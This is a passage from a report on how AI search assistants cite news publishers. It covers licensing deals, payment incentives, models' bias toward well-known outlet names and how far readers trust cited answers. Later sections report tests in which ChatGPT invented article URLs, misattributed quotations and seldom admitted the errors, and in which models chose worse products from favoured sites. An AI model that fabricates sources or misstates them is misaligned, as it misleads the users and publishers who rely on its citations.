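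Nero's count of seven OpenAI partners among the ten most-cited news sites is also doubtful. BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations*, which uses the same 4 million citations, lists the top ten as Yahoo, Forbes, Seeking Alpha, Reuters, CNBC, Nasdaq, Recharge News, Business Insider, CNET and Bloomberg. Of these, only Business Insider clearly belongs to an OpenAI partner. The status of Reuters is disputed, and CNET's owner is suing OpenAI. Nero may have used another list, but this one gives little support to the idea that OpenAI's partners dominate on every platform.

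AP's absence from Gemini's citations is also weaker evidence than it looks. BuzzStream collected its data in the week starting 27 January 2026, using 3,600 prompts about major brands, such as whether Sony is better than Bose. AP's real-time news feed contains little that would help answer such questions. The same prompts may understate what OpenAI's news partners gain and favor partners that publish product comparisons.

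*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding content constant. It tested 117 real product questions on ChatGPT and Gemini in September, three times each. ChatGPT most often showed TechRadar, in 13.8% of answers with sources, and Tom's Guide, in 12.0%. Gemini most often showed PCMag, in 12.4%. All three sites review gadgets and are free to read, so neither evergreen content nor free access easily explains why the top sites differ between the two assistants. OpenAI pays Future, which owns TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while PCMag's owner, Ziff Davis, is suing OpenAI. The deal could have lifted Future's sites on ChatGPT, or the dispute could have held PCMag back.

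### The website and the developer interface

Researchers often collect answers through an API because it is easier to automate than a website. If the API and the website cite different sources, researchers can miss a home advantage or find one that doesn't exist. The Hamburg figures for Welt and Bild suggest that this problem is real.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API by sending each question to the website and then, a fraction of a second after the answer arrived, to the API. On average, the two answers shared only 12.0% of their source websites, and in 60.9% of pairs they shared none. Some of this is ordinary variation, since ChatGPT's website also changes its sources when someone repeats a question. But two runs on the website shared 26.0% of their sources and two runs through the API shared 37.9%, so the two products differ by more than chance.

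Gemini's website and API also differ, but in the other direction. The API was 44.4 percentage points more likely than the website to show YouTube and 29.1 points more likely to show Reddit. A researcher who compared ChatGPT's website with Gemini's API would find far more professional publishers on ChatGPT, and might attribute the difference to OpenAI's deals when it comes partly from the choice of interface.

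The scope of a licence could explain some of the gap between OpenAI's two products. Several announcements refer only to ChatGPT. Fortune reported that Axel Springer's articles would feed answers in ChatGPT, and OpenAI described the Guardian's deal in terms of ChatGPT's users. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, The Washington Post's deal covers the ChatGPT search product. The announced News Corp deal is broader, letting OpenAI display articles in response to users' questions and "enhance its products". If OpenAI applied these limits strictly, Axel Springer, the Guardian and the Post would be cited less often in the API than in ChatGPT, but News Corp would not.

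The evidence for this is mixed. Welt's fall in the API fits, as does the absence of Reuters there. But Axios's deal is also for answers to ChatGPT users' questions, according to Digiday, and Axios still received 6.7% of the news citations from OpenAI's models in Yang's data, which presumably came through the API. No News Corp title reached the top 20 in that data, despite the broader wording of News Corp's deal. Announcements also leave out most of what a contract contains, so they don't reliably show what OpenAI is allowed to do.

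In the shopping test, TechRadar, Tom's Guide and Tom's Hardware, all Future titles, appeared more often on ChatGPT's website than in the API. The scope of Future's licence could explain this, but the API also showed fewer reviews in general and more manufacturers' sites, such as Nvidia's and Asus's, so the gap may reflect a broader shift away from reviews. Checking whether unlicensed review sites show a similar drop in the API would help separate the two explanations, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not sort sites by licence. They also warn that the website and the API may run different models, so they don't attribute the gap to the interface alone.

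### Studies that could identify the cause

Counting more citations would not settle whether the deal explains the gap. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) covers two million citations and compares pages within the same website, which removes differences in reputation between sites. It still reports its results as associations, because better pages may also differ in unmeasured ways, and it recommends natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one thing for some subjects and not for others. The signing of a licensing deal is an imperfect natural experiment, because publishers and AI companies choose when to sign.

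Le Figaro, which OpenAI signed on 18 November 2026, would be a good test case. Suppose its share of ChatGPT's citations on French news rose from 4% before the deal to 7% afterwards, while the share of similar unlicensed papers rose from 4% to 5%. Le Figaro would have gained two percentage points more than those papers, which would be a first estimate of the deal's effect. Suppose it also gained one point more than them on Gemini, perhaps because it had published several scoops. Subtracting that leaves one point specific to ChatGPT. Unlike the comparison for June, this calculation would remove any tendency ChatGPT already had to cite Le Figaro more.

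No published study appears to have isolated the effect of these deals on citations. The closest is *Should News Organizations Share Data with Generative AI?* (Han, Zheng and Rui, 2025), which examines traffic to major news organisations after they began working with OpenAI. To estimate what would have happened without the deal, the study uses a synthetic control for each partner, a weighted mix of other sites whose past traffic closely followed the partner's. Han, Zheng and Rui found that the deals increased visits, and attributed this to direct links and greater brand awareness. This is better causal evidence than any of the citation counts, but it concerns traffic rather than citations. Larger feature boxes or publicity about the deal could bring in more visitors even if ChatGPT chose its sources as before.

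*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, uses a related method to study the opposite decision, blocking AI crawlers. It compares publishers that blocked crawlers with publishers that didn't, before and after the block. PPC Land reports that the April 2026 version found about 7% less weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking. Publishers blocked crawlers at different times, which helps separate the effect of a block from whatever else was happening in a given month. OpenAI's deals were also staggered, from Axios in January 2025 to Le Figaro nearly two years later.

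Companies such as OtterlyAI could run a study like this on records they already hold. OtterlyAI's chief executive, Thomas Peham, says the company monitors AI answers every day. The main difficulty would be deciding what changed and when. A publisher might sign a deal in May, allow OpenAI's crawler in June and start its feed in September. Folha de S.Paulo's deal also ended a lawsuit, so a rise in its citations could reflect the end of the lawsuit as much as the licence. Researchers would need to record crawler permissions and feed dates separately, and look at publishers that changed only their crawler permissions or only their feed.

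The end of a contract would be equally informative, because OpenAI loses its rights while the publisher stays as famous as before. Future would have been a good test because ChatGPT cites its sites so often, but it has just renewed its partnership with OpenAI (Kerr, 2026, *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*). AP's archive contract did run out, but it may not have affected search at all.

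Researchers could also keep the text the same and vary the publisher. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment that placed matched articles on different platforms. Articles on platforms that AI search already favoured were cited sooner, while posts on a self-hosted WordPress site had no citations after a week, even when the site had 40 of them. Similar conditions arise every day, because licensed and unlicensed newspapers often run the same news agency story within minutes of each other. Researchers could record which copy ChatGPT cites and whether other assistants cite the same one.

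To learn how a deal works, outsiders would also need to see the sources that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite. OpenAI's API reports both retrieved and cited sources, and in the shopping test it returned an average of 37 pages per question and cited about three. If licensed pages were over-represented among the 37, the advantage would come from the index or its ranking, whereas if their share rose only among the three, it would come from how the model chooses among the pages it receives. ChatGPT's website, where partners may matter most, doesn't give outsiders such a complete list. OpenAI could test the effect of the deals itself by repeating a sample of real questions with its partners' feeds switched off.

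## How payment terms give an assistant reasons to favour or avoid a source

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its partners' lead on ChatGPT comes from their contracts. But some payment terms have leaked or appeared in company accounts, and they show what an AI company can gain or lose when its assistant cites one publisher instead of another.

A company that ranks sources has a conflict of interest when it makes or saves money by putting one page ahead of another that would serve the reader at least as well. The conflict can favour a publisher that has a licensing deal, as critics of the deals usually assume, or work against it, because some contracts require the company to pay for every citation. An incentive in either direction is not evidence that anyone acted on it. The engineers who tune a ranking may not know what their employer pays any publisher, and a company that gave worse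 answers to save fractions of a cent could lose users who are worth far more.

### Two equally good articles

Suppose an assistant gets the same question 10,000 times, and two articles answer it equally well. Article A comes from a publisher with a licensing deal, and article B comes from a free site without one. Each answer cites one of the two. The figures are invented. The 10,000 answers bring in $200 in advertising revenue unless the table gives another amount, and B costs nothing to use.

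| Contract with A's publisher (invented terms) | Company keeps if it cites A | Company keeps if it cites B | More profitable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $1 million a year, already paid | $200 | $200 | Neither |
| $0.005 per citation | $150 | $200 | B |
| 25% of revenue from answers that cite A | $150 | $200 | B |
| The same 25%, but answers that cite A earn $300 | $225 | $200 | A |
| 5% of all revenue, paid into a pool that member publishers divide | $190 | $190 | Neither |
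| $0.001 per crawl, with one stored copy serving every answer | $199.999 | $200 | B, by a tenth of a cent |
| $0.005 per citation, and an expected legal cost of $60 for using B | $150 | $140 | A |

Under a fixed fee, citing the publisher more often adds no immediate cost. Whoever signed the deal has a reason to favour the publisher, because they have to justify the $1 million fee, which works out at $1 per citation for a million citations a year and 50 cents for two million. But a publisher whose work the assistant uses heavily can ask for more money at renewal, which is a reason to cite it less.

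Half a cent per citation sounds trivial, but over a billion answers it comes to $5 million. Under a revenue share, the result depends on what each page helps the company earn. If the publisher's share is *s*, citing A pays better only when

(1 − *s*) × revenue with A > revenue with B

With a 25% share, answers that cite A must earn more than $266.67, a third more than answers that cite B. An answer that cites a mattress review might earn that much if it leads to a purchase, but one that cites a report on a flood probably wouldn't. Under the pool, the company pays the same total whichever page it cites, so the pool resembles a fixed fee when the assistant is choosing a source.

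A crawl charge can affect whether an AI search company fetches a page, but it hardly affects the ranking of a page the company has already stored. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a theoretical model of AI search, concludes that crawl prices reward quality only if the search company can estimate how much value a page adds and refuses to pay more than that. A publisher that sets its price too high could therefore be left out of answers before its pages are ranked.

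The last row adds copyright risk. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $600,000 claim has an expected cost of $60, enough to make the licensed article the better buy despite its fee.

### What the real contracts pay for

Meta's deal with People Inc. is the clearest example of a fixed fee. Jon Roberts, the publisher's chief innovation officer, called it a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Davies. Once Meta has paid the fee, it pays nothing more when its assistant cites People Inc. again.

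OpenAI's 2024 contract with the same publisher, then called Dotdash Meredith, combined a fixed payment of $16 million a year with a variable one for the use of the publisher's content in ChatGPT's output, as heise online's *OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith more than 16 million for data* reported from the parent company's results. Jia and colleagues class this contract as a lump-sum deal and say that such deals do not appear to tie payment to usage, so they seem to have missed the variable payment.

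OpenAI's leaked deck for publishers split the money in a similar way. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI's Strategy for Publisher Partnerships Unveiled in Leaked Deck*, a summary of Adweek's report, describes a "guaranteed value" for access to a publisher's archive and a "variable value" that depended on how many users engaged with its linked or displayed content. The deck also offered priority placement. If the signed contracts kept these terms, OpenAI agreed to display partners prominently and to pay them more when users engaged with their content. The fixed payment would then give OpenAI a reason to cite partners and the variable payment a reason to avoid citing them, but outsiders can't tell which is stronger because the variable rates are secret. OpenAI said that Adweek's report contained outdated information, and its current contracts are confidential. When a moderator asked Varun Shetty in June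 2026 whether OpenAI might share advertising revenue with publishers, he answered "Not at this point", Tobitt reported.

Amazon's deals with two publishers appear to give it different incentives. The press has reported Amazon's payment to The New York Times as an annual sum, whereas Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has a usage-based deal, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. If Alexa could answer a question equally well from the Times or the Mirror, using the Mirror would add to Amazon's bill and using the Times presumably wouldn't.

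In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, publishers set their own terms and are paid for "delivered value". AI developers browse the offers and license content for particular kinds of answer. Developers seem most likely to avoid expensive sources when they can compare prices side by side, as they can here. EMARKETER's *Usage-based deals could reshape AI content monetization models* predicted that AI companies paying by use might limit paid content to cut costs, or favour the publishers with the lowest rates and start a price war. Cost isn't the only consideration, since Microsoft found in its own tests that premium content improved Copilot's answers. Microsoft is in an awkward position, however, because it both runs the marketplace and buys from it for Copilot.

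Google has avoided large lump sums. Its pilot pays a publisher only when Google judges that the publisher's content contributed "significantly" to an AI answer, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026) in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. Participants see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it. About 100 publishers are taking part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One early participant is on course for more than $1 million a year, while some smaller sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*. Under these terms, Google could save money without changing its citations by raising the threshold for a significant contribution, and publishers would see only a smaller monthly total.

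Perplexity has removed the advertising that funded its original payments to publishers, over concerns about trust. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a subscription that would pass 80% of its revenue to publishers according to visits, citations and use by AI agents. Because that share is fixed, Perplexity has little reason to prefer one source to another. ProRata, which promises to pay out half of its advertising revenue, also has little reason to do so, as long as every source in an answer belongs to a member.

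Yahoo joined a licensing pool in November 2026 for its AI search engine, Scout. It pays a blanket fee tied to revenue to the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses content for publishers of all sizes (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective divides the money by use. Its rules consider how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher, according to the passage that Deck (2026) excerpted for Nieman Lab under the same title. The money for one more citation of a small local paper would therefore come from other members' shares, without raising Yahoo's fee.

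Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site charge AI crawlers $0.001 or more per page. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that a million paid fetches at the minimum price would yield $1,000 before Cloudflare's cut. Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays. In *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is now experimenting with payment by use. One partner, Ceramic.ai, plans to pay publishers when their content appears in its search results. Because payment would be due on retrieval, an assistant built on such a search service would save nothing by leaving the page uncredited.

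### Large publishers get the friendlier terms

The type of contract tends to vary with the size of the publisher. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) explains that bulk licences suit large parties because a single negotiation covers a broad archive and gives the publisher predictable income. Negotiating a separate deal for each of thousands of small sites would cost too much. Rijo likewise finds that direct deals go mostly to the largest groups, and Google's metered pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones.

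If AI companies respond to these incentives at all, they will favour big publishers, whose extra citations are free, over small ones that charge by use. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if an engineer told to reduce the cost per answer limited calls to metered sources. Large publishers don't all prefer flat fees, though. Digiday found that publishers negotiating with Google wanted hybrid deals, with a fixed sum plus payments that rise with use. One executive said publishers should assume that an upfront payment won't be repeated. A publisher that wins hybrid terms protects its income but also gives the AI company a reason to use its work less.

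### Free copies of the same news

An AI company can avoid a paid source only if another source has the same information, which is usually the case in news. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, a working paper partly from Microsoft Research, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) split articles about the US war with Iran into single facts and comments. They then traced which ones the answers to 1,974 search queries relied on. On average, 22.4 publishers had reported each cited news fact. Only 27.2% of the cited items, comments included, came from a single publisher.

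The war was heavily covered, so the average would be lower for a planning dispute in a small town. Comments also had fewer duplicates than news. The incentive to switch to a free source is therefore strongest for widely reported facts and weakest for exclusive reporting and distinctive opinion. When the facts are widely reported, a publisher that charges by use competes with every outlet that repeated its story, and also with data brokers. According to Pachal, Exa sells the full text of web pages at $1 per thousand, the same as Cloudflare's minimum price. People Inc.'s Roberts complains that such brokers take the content for free.

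Mobius and colleagues propose paying publishers for facts instead of links. A shared index would record which publishers carried each fact and when, and a rule would divide the money among them. An equal split among the publishers that carried a fact would give established outlets with large newsrooms about 42% of the total. Paying only the outlet that published first would raise their share to 46–50%, but would concentrate payments on a few large originators. The choice of rule hardly matters if the index includes only the articles retrieved for one answer, because 86.2% of the cited items then look unique.

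The proposal is about fair payment, but it would also weaken the conflict of interest. If the AI company owes the same amount for a fact whichever page it links, it saves no money by citing a free copy. That holds only if the publishers entitled to the money belong to the scheme. Microsoft has not said that its marketplace will work this way.

### Lawsuits as a cost of citing

*Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026), a law article on AI search, lists copyright infringement, unfair competition and unjust enrichment among the claims that websites might bring, and treats licensing as one possible remedy. A licence reduces the AI company's legal risk in every answer that uses the publisher's text. This gives the company a reason to favour a licensed publisher even over a free page with the same facts, especially when the assistant would reproduce a long passage.

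A publisher that is already suing is a greater risk because each new answer based on its articles could become evidence. An AI company's lawyers may therefore want the assistant to avoid them. That could help explain why ChatGPT never cited The New York Times in Goodie's data, though the Times also blocks OpenAI's crawlers. If lawyers steer an assistant this way, the publisher's rivals gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their work.

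### Do citations follow the money?

In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data for June 2026, ChatGPT favoured OpenAI's partners, while Perplexity and Google AI Overviews showed little or no preference for their owners' partners. This roughly fits these incentives, since OpenAI pays large fixed fees and Perplexity's early deals shared revenue. But three companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI's contracts also include feeds and display rights that could raise citations regardless of cost. OpenAI also makes some variable payments, which should have weakened ChatGPT's preference for its partners.

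People Inc. is a better comparison because it has a flat-fee deal with Meta and takes part in Microsoft's usage-based marketplace. If price affected ranking, Meta's assistant should cite People Inc.'s magazines more than Copilot does, measured against similar unlicensed magazines on each assistant. The two assistants differ in many other ways, so it would be more convincing if one AI company moved a publisher from a flat fee to payment by use while keeping the same feed and crawler permissions. That would come close to isolating the effect of price.

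### Advertising and paid inclusion

Search engines had conflicts of interest long before they had licensing deals. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they warned that advertising-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of the risks of phoning while driving. They wrote that a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those advertisers. They considered selling places in the results more insidious than advertising, because users couldn't tell which pages deserved to be there.

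Some search engines soon sold a middle option called paid inclusion. A website's owner paid for the engine to crawl its pages more fully or more often, and the engine promised no higher rank in return. A partner feed gives a publisher much the same benefit. But pricing can conflict with a promise about rank. Yahoo's 2004 version of paid inclusion charged for each click as well as for inclusion, so Yahoo earned more when paying pages ranked higher, whatever its policy was.

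In a licensing deal the AI company pays the publisher, whereas in advertising the advertiser pays the AI company. An advertiser will leave if its ads don't reach readers, which puts constant pressure on the company selling the space. A publisher with a flat fee is paid even if nobody sees its articles, so in this respect licensing creates a milder conflict of interest. It also involves much less money. OpenAI's target for advertising revenue is $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), whereas its largest reported news contract, with News Corp, averages about $50 million a year.

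OpenAI promises that advertising will not influence ChatGPT's answers. The two conflicts can still overlap, because some subjects attract more advertising than others. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company aims to place ads only near chats that are safe and suitable for brands, so an answer about mattresses is more likely to qualify than one about a massacre. A company could therefore value a publisher of product reviews above a better newspaper, even if it shares no revenue with either. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, made a related point when he told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features.

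OpenAI's assurance about publishers is narrower than its promise about advertisers. In 2024 it said that ChatGPT search "won't preference" partners. Read literally, that would still allow the company to avoid partners that charge for each use.

### Reporting on a company that pays you

The deals also create a conflict of interest for newsrooms, which have to cover the companies that pay their owners. People Inc., for example, reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors.

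Microsoft says that publishers in its marketplace keep their editorial independence. But an editor who knows that a contract is up for renewal may treat the AI company more gently without being asked, which is a likelier danger than direct control over articles. The Decoder raised a broader worry about OpenAI's publisher programme, that news organisations which had already adapted to Google would become dependent on another distributor. OpenAI asked the companies in its first advertising test to submit public statements about it for review, according to guidelines that Digiday saw. There is no public evidence that its contracts with publishers contain anything similar.

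Some paid outlets have felt free to criticise their deals. On the day The Atlantic announced its OpenAI deal in May 2024, it published "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI", an essay by Damon Beres, one of its own editors. Staff at The Atlantic and Business Insider also protested publicly. These cases show that a deal doesn't silence a newsroom, but they can't show which stories an editor decided not to pursue. Comparing a newsroom's coverage before and after its deal would be a first step towards finding those stories.

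Some publications often disclose their conflicts of interest when they cover AI companies. Vox has added a line to articles about OpenAI saying that its parent company has a partnership with the firm and that its reporting remains independent. When The Verge covered Microsoft's marketplace in *Microsoft publisher content marketplace ai licensing*, Roth identified "Verge parent Vox Media" as one of the companies helping to design it. The New York Times, which has the opposite conflict, tells readers of its articles about OpenAI that it is suing the company.

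These notices disclose the relationship but not the payment terms, which affect what the publisher has to gain. A publisher paid a flat fee mainly needs the AI company to renew the deal. A publisher paid a share of revenue earns more when the assistant grows, so it has a financial interest in the success of a product its reporters may be reviewing. Participants in Google's pilot don't know the payment formula, so a publisher whose payments fell after it ran a critical article could not tell whether the two were connected.

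## Whether citation makes a source more believed, and whether licensed sources are cited accurately

An assistant can lean towards certain newspapers even if nobody has written a ranking rule that favours them. Its language model may have learned in training to associate some outlets' names with reliable text, and may pick their articles for that reason. Readers may also believe an answer more because they recognise the outlet it cites. Researchers have tested both ideas and checked whether assistants accurately cite publishers that have licensing deals with the assistants' developers.

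### The same story under another name

The usual way to test whether a model favors certain outlets is to keep the text fixed and change the outlet's name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) did this with twelve language models from six companies in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. Each model received two news stories with the same content, tagged with different outlets, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. The larger models picked some outlets much more often than others. Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets in much the same order, even when the models came from different companies.

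Khan and colleagues then used real articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. When they swapped the outlets' names among the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Models would pick a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the bias, so a developer would need more than a prompt instruction to make a model ignore who published an article.

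In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) ran a similar test with screenshots of six neutral articles. They changed only the masthead and asked models that can process images whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, measuring how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". For one small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the scores correspond to a 99.8% chance of "yes" under the masthead of The New York Times and about 1% under that of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The model's ranking of eight outlets mostly matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. One exception was the Daily Mail, which the model ranked above the Daily Mirror.

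Liao and Cao also prepared well-sourced and suspicious-looking versions of the same facts, and the outlet's name affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the version did. However, they asked about the source rather than the article, so it was reasonable for the outlet's name to weigh heavily in the answer.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 models choose between contradictory sources. It gave them pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and companies, with each pair differing in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were invented too, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result. Most models still gave more weight to government bodies than to newspapers, and more to newspapers than to private individuals or social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations.

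These preferences could reverse when a less trusted source's claim appeared more than once. News sites often copy each other, so a model might choose an error repeated on several sites over a licensed newspaper's correct figure.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how much such preferences can worsen the choices models make for users. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, but not news. Every model favoured some websites over others that offered equally suitable items, and the models largely agreed on which. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were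 reversed, they did so 2% of the time.

Hiding the websites' names and addresses weakened the preference, and restoring only the addresses brought most of it back. This is relevant to assistants because the model normally receives search results with their addresses attached.

If models treat news the same way, they could favor an article from a well-regarded outlet over a better one from an obscure outlet, even without any payment or special rule. A deal might also do little for an outlet that models rate poorly, and The Sun may be an example. ChatGPT rarely cited it in IPPR's audit despite News Corp's deal with OpenAI, and Liao and Cao's model scored it second from last. These were different models, so the match is only suggestive.

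### Where a model's preference could come from

Models' rankings of news outlets may come from the web text they first learn from, in which people praise, quote and criticise newspapers. To test a simple version of this explanation, Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten huge collections of such text. The counts didn't predict the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. But a count can't distinguish praise from complaint, so web text may still be the main cause, and Khan and colleagues leave the question open.

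Liao and Cao also suspect that the training text affects how models rate outlets. In one of their models, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated outlets was nearly five times as wide as in another model of the same size. The two models also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training text.

Developers then train a model further by rewarding better answers, and this stage can change its preferences among sources too. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Meta's Llama, one given Meta's own further training and the other trained on answers written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The two models differed markedly in which sources they preferred.

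Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding the choice that better met the user's request. Each product carried the name of one of two invented shops. In one version of the training, the better product came from the same shop 80% of the time. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models picked that shop's product in 70% to 75% of cases, up from about 50% before training. No preference appeared when each shop had supplied the better product half the time. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for judging quality.

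A licensing deal could create a preference in the same way, without anyone intending it. Suppose a partner feed gives a model full articles from one newspaper, while the model gets only short extracts from others. Answers based on the partner's articles will often be better, so training will tend to reward them. The model may then learn to pick that newspaper's name even when a rival has the better article. Nobody has tested this with news publishers. The effect would depend on whether partners' articles appear in the searches that developers use for training, which outsiders don't know.

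Training on a licensed archive is a less obvious cause of a model favouring a publisher. Decades of Associated Press stories can teach a model facts and a writing style, but they contain little about whether the AP is trustworthy. No study has shown that such training makes a model favour the publisher. Different companies' models agree even though the companies have licensed different archives or none, which suggests that any such effect is small. Alibaba has no known deal with The New York Times, yet its model gave that newspaper the highest score.

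Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of an open model, one with a newspaper's archive and one without, and then swapping the outlet names on identical stories. They could also check whether OpenAI's models rank OpenAI's partners higher than other companies' models do. Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, but they didn't separate licensed outlets from unlicensed ones.

### What links do to readers' trust

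*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether reference links make an AI answer more believable. In the experiment, 4,927 people, representative of American adults, saw answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control affects crime. Some saw answers with links, and others saw the same information without them.

Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect of links was clear for the questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six, which included questions on gun control, immigration and vaccines.

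Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw an AI answer without links. In a smaller result excerpted from another experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people also rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when they came with citations.

Li and Aral varied whether the links were real, but not which outlets they led to. The available evidence on the effect of a familiar name is a survey of 1,000 people in Britain that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer, compared with around 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% of those who completely distrusted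 the source.

The association's members sell licences to AI companies, so the finding suits them. It is also a correlation between two opinions. People who trust the Guardian may be more trusting in general, or may already agree with the kind of answer that cites it. An experiment could settle this by showing everyone the same answer and randomly varying which newspaper the link names, as researchers have done with models.

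If citing well-known outlets makes answers more believable, AI companies have a reason to cite them that has nothing to do with accuracy. The BBC has warned that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted brand, even when the answer is wrong.

### How often readers check, and what they prefer

Almost half of the people in the Ipsos survey who trusted a source said they would click on at least one link. Actual clicks seem much rarer. In TollBit's data for late 2025, only about one AI user in a hundred clicked through even to publishers with licensing deals. The survey and the click data measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest people overestimate how often they check.

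The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, which covers Reuters Institute research, also concludes that people rarely verify AI answers. Google has argued in a legal dispute that users can check the sources of false claims in its AI Overviews. The Decoder agrees that they could but says they don't. Among chatbot users who click, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% of search engine users. Chatbot users are more likely to click to verify a claim or find out about the source.

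Users' choices between answers don't give AI companies much reason to pick good sources either. Yang analysed 1,534 cases in which an AI Search Arena user compared two answers that both cited news and chose one as better. Neither the quality of the cited outlets nor their political leaning was significantly linked to the choice. Answer length mattered more, and users tended to prefer longer answers.

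Readers may still care about sources despite this result. Most of the news citations went to high-quality outlets, so users seldom had to choose between a good newspaper and a bad one. They were also voting on whole answers, and may not have looked at the links. Still, the result suggests that a company could shift citations from one respectable newspaper to another without many users objecting.

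### Early tests of partners' citations

Publishers that signed with OpenAI expected accurate links, and several announced that they would get them. In June 2024, Nieman Lab asked ChatGPT about major investigations by OpenAI's partners and got made-up URLs for at least ten publications besides Business Insider, including the Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Le Monde.

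One Nieman Lab test concerned the Financial Times' exposure of fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company. ChatGPT correctly said that the newspaper had broken the story, but linked to other sites that had summarised it. When asked for the original article, it gave an address on the newspaper's site that didn't exist. The model seemed to be predicting the likely address. OpenAI's promised citation features were still in development at the time. Nieman Lab tested only OpenAI's partner publishers, so its results don't show whether other publishers fared better or worse.

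The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested ChatGPT search on both groups that autumn. It took 200 quotations from 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT where each came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), 153 answers were partly or wholly wrong, and ChatGPT acknowledged a problem in only seven. It often misidentified articles from the New York Post and The Atlantic, although both had deals and allowed all of OpenAI's crawlers.

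ChatGPT also credited Time, another partner, with a reader's letter published in the Orlando Sentinel, one of several newspapers suing OpenAI. An error can therefore give a partner a citation it may not want. OpenAI called the test atypical and said the Tow Center had withheld the data needed to address the mistakes.

In February 2025, the Tow Center put excerpts from 20 publishers to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that more than 60% of the answers were incorrect. The results for individual publishers didn't follow the deals closely:

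- Time had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.
- The San Francisco Chronicle belongs to Hearst, an OpenAI partner. ChatGPT identified one of its ten excerpts and gave no link for it.
- The Texas Tribune had a deal with Perplexity, whose paid version linked to republished copies of its articles for three of ten excerpts.
- National Geographic had no deal with Perplexity and blocked its crawlers, yet the free version identified all ten excerpts from its paywalled articles.

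The Tow Center's test shows that a licensing deal did not guarantee a correct citation. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told CJR that the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not committed to complete accuracy. Ten excerpts are too few to rank publishers, and the Tow Center ran each one only once per tool. The task was also unusual, since few people use an assistant to trace a quotation.

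In a 2025 study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sourcing in 31%. The study measured the assistants' general reliability rather than the effect of licensing deals.

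### Newer systems and the missing comparison

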